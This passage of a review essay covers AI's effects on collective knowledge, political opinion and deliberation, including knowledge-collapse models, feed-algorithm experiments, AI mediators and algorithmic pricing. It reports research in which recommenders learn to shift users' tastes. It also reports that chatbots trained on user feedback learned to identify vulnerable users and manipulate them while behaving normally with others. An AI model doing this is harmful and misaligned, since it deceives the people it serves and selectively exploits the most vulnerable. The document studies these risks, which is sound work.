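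Fairness can also have delayed benefits. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules after each has changed its own pool of applicants. On the original data, a fairer rule always costs the bank something. Later, it can leave the bank better off with no loss of fairness, provided that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them less costly to the bank than refusing them would. The paper reports such cases in credit-score data.

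They also found that if the bank counts every wrong prediction as a loss, including refusals of people who would have repaid, its results can perversely improve because its applicants have become less creditworthy. When applicants are almost certain to default, the bank makes few mistakes by refusing them.

### Systems that gain by changing people

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, can likewise improve their results by changing their users. Suppose a news app gets 10 clicks a week from a reader whose tastes stay the same. If it showed angrier material instead, it would get 8 clicks a week for ten weeks and then, once the reader's tastes had shifted, 15 a week. The angrier material would get fewer clicks over the first ten weeks (80 rather than 100) but more over a year (710 rather than 520). An algorithm that maximises clicks over a year therefore has an incentive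 to change the reader's tastes, even though its designers never made that a goal.

A short planning horizon does not always prevent an algorithm from learning to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) with algorithms trained to optimize only for the next step. The algorithms could still learn to change their simulated users when an outer training process repeatedly compared several copies and kept the most successful, because copies that changed users had better results later.

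In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues used records of past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for moving those preferences too far from where they would have gone on their own. In simulations, this avoided manipulation while keeping users engaged.

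Williams, Carroll and colleagues later extended the problem to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

Elections and public consultations start from people's preferences. If a recommender has shaped those preferences to serve its training objective, the outcome of a free and accurately counted vote can partly reflect what was easiest to sell. These studies show that the incentive exists and that ordinary training methods can produce recommenders that act on it. They do not show that any real recommender has changed what a public wants, because their users were simulated. Carroll's remedy also requires someone to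 decide how people's views would have developed without the system, which is likely to be controversial in politics.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

The most developed model of a slow collective loss is about knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from February, ask what happens to a community's shared knowledge when AI agents give everyone good personal advice. Their argument has five steps:

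1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless by itself.
2. Effort produces both. People who work on a problem learn about their own case (a private signal) and also add a little to what everyone knows (a public signal).
3. People choose their effort for the private benefit alone, because each person's contribution to the common stock is too small to come back to them. A programmer who fixes a rare bug gains from the repair, while a public write-up of it mostly helps others.
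4. An AI agent supplies context-specific advice. The more accurate the advice is, the less people gain from their own effort, and the less effort they make.
5. The common stock therefore gets fewer contributions while the world keeps changing and making old knowledge obsolete. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding for the next generation, which contributes less still.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by *X*, the precision of the community's best estimate of a changing world. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high *X* means little uncertainty. It changes according to

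1/*X*(*t*+1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *λIe*) + *Σ*²

Here *e* is effort per person, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and *Σ*² is how much the world changes in one period. Suppose the variance is 0.2 and change in the world adds 0.1 per period. If everyone stops learning, the variance rises to 0.3 and then 0.4, and *X* falls from 5 to 3.3 and then 2.5.

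Whether knowledge shrinks or collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people's effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces the stock of knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community's knowledge falls to zero once it drops below that point.

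More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the level of knowledge at which a healthy community settles. At a certain accuracy the two meet, and beyond it any community eventually loses all its knowledge, however much it had at the start. A small improvement in the AI near this threshold can therefore turn a moderate long-run loss into a total one.

The figure of 4 comes from the case where almost no knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain a very small stock *X* is proportional to *X*², while the effort people actually make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that exponent is above 2, so actual effort shrinks faster than the required effort as *X* falls.

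An elasticity of 4 is very high, since it means a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity for any field, but they expect it to be lower in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training keeps effort up. By that reasoning, civic knowledge is at greater risk than medical knowledge, because nobody needs a licence to vote or sit on a council.

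Total collapse also depends heavily on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. If it had even a little value on its own, people would still have a reason to learn about their own situations after general knowledge had disappeared. Their effort would add to the shared stock of general knowledge, which might stay very low but could not stay at zero.

The paper relaxes some of its other assumptions. In games and formal proofs, a computer can check its own results, so AI can discover things without relying on human learning. Acemoglu and colleagues model this "synthetic data" as a fixed amount of new general knowledge each period. The worst outcome is then a small stock of general knowledge instead of none, but more accurate personal advice still shrinks that stock. They also let AI improve the pooling of what people learn. General knowledge still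 vanishes as the advice becomes ever more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to compensate. Finally, they let people learn about their own case while contributing less to general knowledge. This changes the critical elasticity, but collapse remains possible unless the two kinds of learning are completely separate.

### A limit on accuracy

In the model, making AI advice more accurate improves welfare up to a point and then reduces it, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who makes the advice less accurate by adding random noise. In the best policy they find, the regulator first blocks the advice completely until shared knowledge has recovered, then allows it permanently with its accuracy capped at the best level. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026),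 a summary for general readers, describes a two-phase policy as generally necessary, but in the paper a community that starts with enough knowledge can skip the first phase.

The case for a temporary ban depends on the paper's measure of welfare, which is an average over an infinite future, so any temporary period has no weight. Worse advice to patients during a ten-year ban would not affect the result. A ban also would not rescue a community whose knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point that exists even without AI.

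The permanent limit could be hard to set safely. The paper shows that when people pool knowledge very widely, the ratio of the best accuracy to the accuracy that causes collapse approaches 1/*α*, where *α* describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. A tipping point exists only if *α* is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is then more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues find the gap between the two levels reassuring, but a regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot it by a quarter would cause the collapse that the policy was meant to prevent.

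### Objections to the knowledge-collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, wrote partly to correct posts on social media that presented the collapse as mathematically guaranteed. They accept that AI may discourage people from contributing to shared knowledge, but raise five objections to the model:

1. It has two fixed categories of knowledge, so it can record the loss of old skills but not the appearance of new ones.
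2. It assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, although AlphaFold did so by predicting the structures of proteins.
3. It depends on the elasticity of effort, which the paper does not measure and which probably varies widely between occupations.
4. People have raised similar alarms since Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and societies have adapted each time.
5. Its proposed limit on accuracy is politically unrealistic, because no company wants to make its own product worse and no leading country wants a rule that holds back its industry.

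The paper's extensions partly answer the objection about AI's own discoveries, but not the others. Kallel and El Louadi say the model sets AI's contribution to general knowledge at zero. This overlooks the synthetic-data extension, but that extension adds the same amount of knowledge however accurate the AI is. They propose a contribution that grows with accuracy, and if it grows fast enough, better AI leaves a community knowing more. They point to structural biology, mathematics and weather prediction as fields where AI already adds to shared knowledge, so a fixed contribution looks too pessimistic there. It may be more realistic for civic knowledge, because a computer can check a proof but has no comparable way to check whether a town understands its own budget.

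*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) also lets AI add to shared knowledge. It models an online archive to which people and language models contribute, with moderators who decide how much AI material to admit. Depending on the settings, the archive grows healthily, oscillates or declines. The researchers fitted the model to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT. However, they define the accuracy of an AI answer as the archive's quality multiplied by a skill factor that is always below one, so AI material can enlarge the archive but can never directly raise its average quality. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises Wikipedia, but not for a system that proves new theorems.

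The most serious objection is that no one has measured the elasticity, which determines whether the model predicts a moderate loss or a total one. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as early signs of the effect, but those figures do not measure the elasticity. People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they learn, which the model cannot represent because it has only one kind of effort.

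None of the extensions covers new categories of knowledge. Letting people separate the two kinds of learning changes the balance between them without adding a third. No extension could settle the historical objection, which is about how far to trust forecasts of this kind. Kallel and El Louadi themselves concede that an AI agent differs from earlier tools such as writing, which stored the results of reasoning, because it can do the reasoning itself.

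They allow that limits may be politically feasible in particular sectors, since some professions already regulate the form of advice. They prefer to improve the pooling of human knowledge, a remedy the paper also supports.

Kallel and El Louadi wrongly write that the model predicts AI advice will itself deteriorate as shared knowledge declines, and they call this its most distinctive claim. In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, the accuracy of the advice is a fixed number, so the advice stays good while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. A test that found consistently accurate advice would therefore count against Kallel and El Louadi's version of the theory but not against the original.

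### One aggregator or many

Pooling knowledge can also go wrong when AI does it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread. Each person begins with one piece of evidence about a question. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, until everyone agrees. Ideally, everyone's evidence would count equally, but people with many listeners usually count for too much.

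The paper adds an AI aggregator that learns from what people currently believe and reports back to them. Its output *a* changes according to

*a*(*t*+1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*)*m*(*t*)

where *m* is a weighted average of current beliefs and *ρ* is how much the aggregator keeps from its previous output. A low *ρ* means fast updating. People then mix the aggregator's output into their own beliefs, which become its next training data.

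The researchers apply this to a majority and a minority whose members mostly listen to their own side. They ask whether any weighting of the two groups in the training data would bring the final consensus closer to the ideal, whatever the degree of segregation (within a set range) and however much each group relies on the AI. A range of weightings would do so if the aggregator updates slowly, but essentially none would if it updates faster than a certain threshold. A fast aggregator learns from beliefs that it has just influenced, so it amplifies the distortions already present.

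The theorem shows only that designers cannot rely on a fast aggregator when they do not know which society they face. Such an aggregator may still help in a particular society. The model also assumes that no new evidence arrives after the first round, so people have nothing outside the loop to correct them. Real communities keep learning from events, which should weaken the effect.

Unbalanced training data can make learning worse no matter how fast the aggregator updates. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally, this happens whenever the majority, which is 67% of the population, has more than 80% of the weight in the training data. When people rely only lightly on the AI, giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation, but overcorrects when the groups mix freely and backfires when they hardly mix.

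The last part of the paper compares one aggregator with several. Each group now has first-hand evidence about a different topic, as residents of one district might know its hospital and residents of another its factory. Using a separate aggregator for each topic, trained only on the group that knows about it, improves learning on every topic. Replacing these with a single aggregator makes learning worse on at least one. This follows fairly directly from the set-up, because the single aggregator must use the same weights for both topics, while each separate one draws only on the informed group. Still, the set-up resembles the present market in one respect, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on three families of models.

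The two papers that Acemoglu co-wrote reach different results about pooling because people pool different things in each model. In the knowledge-collapse model, people pool fresh evidence from their own effort, and pooling always helps. In this one, they pool beliefs that the AI has already influenced, and pooling can do harm. Better pooling is therefore a safe remedy only if people keep producing evidence of their own.

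### From knowledge to political power

None of these models measures self-government, but *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest by modeling the capacity of human institutions directly. It is set in a future where AI matches people at most tasks and helps governments allocate resources. AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work, so institutions gradually lose the ability to question what the systems recommend. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values people gave them years earlier.

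In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures are reliable only if the assumed rates of decay are accurate. The point of no return also depends on the assumption that institutions will never find it worthwhile to rebuild lost capacity. Governments do sometimes rebuild at great expense, often after a disaster in which they lacked the capacity they needed.

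The knowledge-collapse model might apply to politics by analogy. Someone who goes to a planning meeting to object to a neighbour's extension wants to win a private argument. In the process, they learn how the council works and give other residents reasons to consider. If an AI agent files the objection instead, the resident may get the same result, but the town loses what they would have learned and shared at the meeting.

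Political power, however, is a relation between people, so it cannot be looked up like a credit score or tested like knowledge. Nor does it always go with knowledge. A dictatorship can have excellent engineers with no say in how it is run, and badly informed voters can still remove a government. A community could therefore suffer the collapse of knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe and still be able to dismiss its rulers, or lose that ability while knowing as much as ever.

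Unlike shared knowledge, which nobody gains when it disappears, the influence that citizens lose often passes to someone else, such as the company that owns the system or the officials who control it. Those who gain influence have a reason to defend it, and, as Jedlička expects, those who lose it may organise against them. The lending and knowledge models include neither group. Their borrowers and learners respond to incentives individually and never form a party, go on strike or vote to ban the system.

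## Controlled experiments on opinion and deliberation

Experiments study real people instead of the simulated users in these models. Researchers randomly assign some people to use an algorithmic system and others to go without it. They use the second group's outcomes to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the first group without the system. Most of the relevant trials measure either the opinions people bring to collective decisions or the quality of their discussions beforehand.

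### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, left some out and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed surveys both before and after this period. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

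Before the trial, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. Each figure below compares participants who switched feeds with those who began on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 percentage points | +0.9 percentage points |
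| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0 percentage points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 percentage points | −0.8 percentage points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 percentage points |
| Index of attitudes to policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

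The differences from switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, while none of those from switching it off is. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is modest. It would move someone from the group's median to about the 55th percentile. The data are compatible with shifts from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's university, the University of St. Gallen, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than the several weeks of the trial. The changes in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

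To find out why only one of the switches had an effect, Gauthier and colleagues examined the first 100 posts in each feed, which some participants recorded with a browser extension. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21% in the chronological one, while news outlets wrote 11% and 27%, respectively. People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists.

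Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. The researchers checked what participants would have seen in that feed at the end of the trial. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Someone who follows ten activists on the algorithm's suggestion will still see their posts after switching it off, which could explain why switching it off did not change participants' opinions.

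This explanation is plausible, but the trial does not prove it, because the two comparisons involve different people. Participants had chosen their starting feed or had never changed the default. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and still found an effect only from switching the algorithm on. However, they could not adjust for unmeasured traits. A desire for control, for example, might lead people both to reject the default and to react differently to what an algorithm shows them.

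The researchers also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. They inferred persistence from the accounts people followed and from the lack of change among long-standing users of the algorithm. A more direct test would be to give the algorithm to people who had not been using it, then take it away from a random half of them some months later.

### What switching an algorithm off can miss

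The best-known earlier experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), only switched the algorithm off. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move some users to a chronological feed and leave the rest on the usual one. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

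Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm had no political effect. But nearly everyone in the study had been using it beforehand, so the trial measured this difference:

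(opinion after years on the algorithm, then three months off it) − (opinion after years on the algorithm, then three more months on it)

Anyone worried about long-term influence wants to know a different one:

(opinion after years on the algorithm) − (opinion after the same years without it)

If the algorithm never influenced anybody, both differences are zero. If it changed people's opinions years ago and the change stuck, the first difference is still zero but the second is not. Suppose the algorithm moved its users by 10 points on some scale, and the effect fades by 5% a year once they stop using it, the rate used in the earlier illustration of civic capacity. After three months without the algorithm, they would have moved back about 0.13 points, which no ordinary survey could detect.

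The null result is evidence against the algorithm having a large influence that wore off within weeks, because a trial of this size would probably have detected it. The algorithm may have had little effect on these attitudes, or its effect may have been lasting. The Meta data cannot distinguish between these possibilities because the study had no group of people who were new to the algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched the algorithm off, but they did find one in their other comparison. On X, then, the null result did not mean that the algorithm had no effect. The same may not hold for Facebook, whose content, owner and algorithm were different. As suggestive evidence that it might, they cite a 2018 experiment in which political polarisation fell among people who were paid to leave Facebook. However, leaving cuts people off from the accounts they already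 follow, and changing the feed does not.

Meta's involvement is less worrying because, according to Princeton SPIA, the company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings. Gauthier and colleagues avoided the issue by working independently, but this left them with a smaller sample and meant they had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

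### Changing what a feed promotes

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) altered only users' exposure to hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

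The extension changed nothing for the first three days of the trial. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that only just exclude zero.

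The content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, even though switching between a platform's standard feeds had no measurable effect. Whether the effect lasts is unknown, because the final survey came the day after the trial. The changes in anger and sadness seem to have been brief, since they appeared in answers to questions inside the feed but not in that survey.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. The rankings changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from a politically balanced list of outlets. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth towards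 the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. General trust in other people rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Six months of a less hostile feed did not produce a larger change than one week did, and the change may have been smaller. This suggests that continued exposure to a feed that influences people in one direction does not necessarily keep changing them. The comparison is rough, because the two trials used different rankings and Stray and colleagues could not alter the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use happens. They think users adapt to a new ranking in about three months, so their results should be close to the long-run effect on an individual.

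### AI as a mediator

Other experiments use AI to help people reason together. The starting point is the Habermas Machine, which researchers led by Google DeepMind's Michael Henry Tessler described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who put communication at the centre of democratic politics. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

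1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, 32 for instance.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or the leading few.
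5. Members vote and write criticisms, which the machine uses to produce revised statements for another vote.

In effect, the system simulates an election among its drafts. The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the election contributed most to how highly people rated the statements.

People endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. At first it weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but it gave the minority extra weight after the round of criticism. Results were similar in a demographically representative sample of the UK.

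Agreement is only one possible aim of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. If thousands of groups used the same machine, whoever chose that rule would influence all of them, much as the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many courts.

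The participants also never address one another directly. They write to the machine, read its summary and write back. They exchange reasons only in a limited sense, because the machine selects which reasons reach the rest of the group.

Experiments in which AI joins a live conversation avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a trial in which 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Each member held different facts, so a group could find the right answer only by pooling them. Groups with an AI facilitator shared more information, mainly because their least active members participated more. Neither AI nor human facilitators significantly increased how often groups chose the right city.

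*Bringing Everyone to the Table* used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a trial published in November 2026, found that AI facilitation did improve decisions. Groups picked the correct candidate 56.5% of the time with it and 32.6% without. Better models may explain the difference between the two studies, but so may the task or chance, since the trial had only 46 groups in each condition. The true effect could be anywhere from a 15% increase in the odds of a correct choice to a sixfold increase.

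AI can also widen the range of arguments. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), people spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI, while a bot introduced arguments nobody had raised. Discussions with the bot covered more arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which a language model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and those who accepted them had better conversations and more respect for their opponents' right to disagree.

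### The case for AI-assisted deliberation

These systems matter because good deliberation is scarce. Tessler and colleagues start from a trilemma posed by political scientist James Fishkin, who holds that mass participation, political equality and careful discussion are hard to achieve together. Elections offer participation and equality without much discussion, while citizens' assemblies offer equality and discussion only to the few people invited. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a new American system for allocating donated kidneys, which was widely praised but took patients, doctors and advocates 20 years to debate and produce.

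Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, say that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. Public hearings are open to more people, but they favour those with free time and confidence over shift workers, parents and people who speak another language. Official consultations can attract thousands of comments that nobody discusses and officials struggle to read.

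Some researchers think AI can remove much of the cost of deliberation by asking people questions that make them reflect, summarising thousands of contributions, and translating or moderating discussions. Adding a participant would then take a little more computing power instead of another trained facilitator. People would still do the reasoning and make the decisions. Enríquez and colleagues want language models kept "at arm's length" from formal democratic decisions, and warn that the models may flatter users, underrepresent minorities or encourage over-reliance.

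AI can also reach people who avoid political opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured this reluctance by asking Americans how many minutes they would spend contemplating their own death to avoid a conversation. They would accept 9.7 minutes to avoid a human from the other party but only 5.1 to avoid a chatbot representing it. In another experiment, Democrats who talked to such a chatbot felt more than half a standard deviation warmer towards Republicans than those who chatted about cats and dogs.

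For most citizens, the realistic alternative to AI-assisted deliberation is no deliberation. Perlman makes the same point about imperfect legal advice, and it applies at least as strongly here. A town where 30 people attend planning meetings might hear from 3,000 through a well-designed system, including many who have never spoken at a meeting. Even if each contributes less than a regular attendee, the town could deliberate more overall.

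That argument depends on AI adding to existing forums. A council might instead treat the summary of 3,000 comments as a reason to stop holding meetings, and residents would lose the only place where they argue face to face. The trials do not measure this risk because their participants had no existing forum to give up. Participants in the Habermas Machine must at least read and write for themselves. Designs such as *Habermolt* (2026) remove that effort by having AI agents deliberate in people's place.

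### How much remains when the AI has gone

Even if a community always has a good AI mediator, its members still need to be able to deliberate without it so they can judge whether it is fair and decide together whether to keep using it.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring unaided deliberation. Some of its 1,173 American participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views on a policy, what they knew and assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was not supposed to supply arguments or take sides. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

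Groups had better discussions after using the chatbot than after watching the video (by 0.31 standard deviations) or reflecting in writing (by 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Written reflection did not improve the discussions and left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, so the chatbot's questions evidently helped in a way that thinking alone did not.

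The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scoring may have favoured the style of argument that the chatbot had just encouraged. Li and colleagues compared Gemma 4's scores with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and considered them reliable. A bigger limitation is that the whole session took about half an hour, so the trial measured how people deliberate minutes after using AI once, not after relying on it for a year.

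Experiments on individual tasks give more cause for concern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some people AI help with reading problems and then took it away. They solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had help, and they skipped more problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews such experiments, describes a similar loss among high-school students who had unrestricted AI help with mathematics. A tutor designed to support learning largely prevented this loss. In a study of people checking claims over several weeks, AI help improved accuracy while it was available, but accuracy on new claims straight afterwards declined from week to week.

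The design of the system seems to matter more than whether AI is used. People did worse afterwards when AI gave them answers, and better, or at least less badly, when it made them think. This is encouraging for builders of deliberation tools, but less so for everyday use. Li and colleagues note that commercial chatbots are designed to answer questions, and do not claim that these would have the same benefit as their own system.

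Changes in opinion can also outlast a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a language model that tried to change their minds on a political issue. One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate change remained. By contrast, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that all but one of the effects of its AI conversations had disappeared by the second survey. Several types of conversation also made people less willing to discuss politics with the group the AI had represented, so they may be poor preparation for talking to real opponents.

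A single follow-up one month after a persuasive conversation can't establish the long-run effect of repeated conversations, because it doesn't show whether the remaining effect will keep fading. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every month, always in the same direction, and 40% of each effect remains a month later. If each effect keeps shrinking to 40% of its size every month, the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total after twelve conversations is 5.4 times the effect of one, and it keeps growing with each further conversation.

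### From individuals to whole communities

Running the same trials for longer would show more about how long effects last, but not about effects that reach everyone. Suppose an algorithm moves its users' opinions by 2 points through what they see in their feeds. It also leads newspapers to write angrier headlines, because those spread better online, and this moves the whole population by another 5 points. A trial that switches the algorithm off for a few thousand people will measure only the 2-point effect, because both groups are exposed to the same headlines.

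Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the Meta study could not detect whether ranking changes what people choose to post. Stray and colleagues say their own trial has the same limitation. They expect a ranking applied to everybody to reduce polarisation further, because calmer users would share calmer posts and politicians would adapt to what the algorithm rewards. This is a reasonable guess, but the effect could be smaller at scale if those who profit from outrage learned to get around the new ranking.

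The results from X have the same gap. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra points out that only about 21% of American adults say they use X, but that they include journalists and politicians, who carry its arguments into newspapers and parliaments. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán adds that nobody knows whether the effect on users themselves grows or fades in the long term.

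Newspapers, canvassers and neighbours also change people's minds, and citizens who have become more conservative can still deliberate and vote, so a change of opinion is not in itself a loss of self-government. The worry is that one company can shift the opinions of millions of people in the same direction by a method they cannot see, which conflicts with Lazar's publicity requirement. About 74% of the participants in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues said they had not noticed any effect of the extension on their experience of X, although they had agreed to install it.

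To estimate effects on a whole debate, researchers have to combine data with a model. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to political retweets on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, then simulated a chronological feed for all users. The audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlapped more in every simulation. When only a tenth of users had the new feed, overlap increased in 86% of simulations. Trials on individuals could not have found this, because audience overlap is a property of the network.

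The model's estimates of how divided the audiences were in a given month correlate only moderately with the real figures (0.61, where 1 would be perfect). The model also assumes that people retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before. Its simulated users can therefore drop a politician or a newspaper but never discover a new one, which excludes the process that Gauthier and colleagues believe makes the algorithm's influence last.

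## Measurements of systems already in use

Trials on individuals miss effects that depend on how many other people use the same system. Observational studies can detect these effects because they follow whole markets, websites or hospitals for months or years after a system is introduced. But nobody assigned the system at random, so the researchers have to find a comparison group and argue that it shows what would have happened without the system.

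### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database in real time, so economists can observe a whole market as it adopts automated pricing. Pricing software that learns from its own past results became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 to measure the software's effect on margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price after tax.

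No register showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if it had at least two such changes within four weeks, and 3,323 stations did. Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, which could have affected their margins even without the software. To address this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They treated that share as a sign of the head office's support for the software, which should have little to do with local conditions at any one station.

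Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no clear change. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not move if only one adopted. If both did, they rose by about 38%. The effect grew with time:

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Change in the chance of matching a rival's price cut within five minutes |
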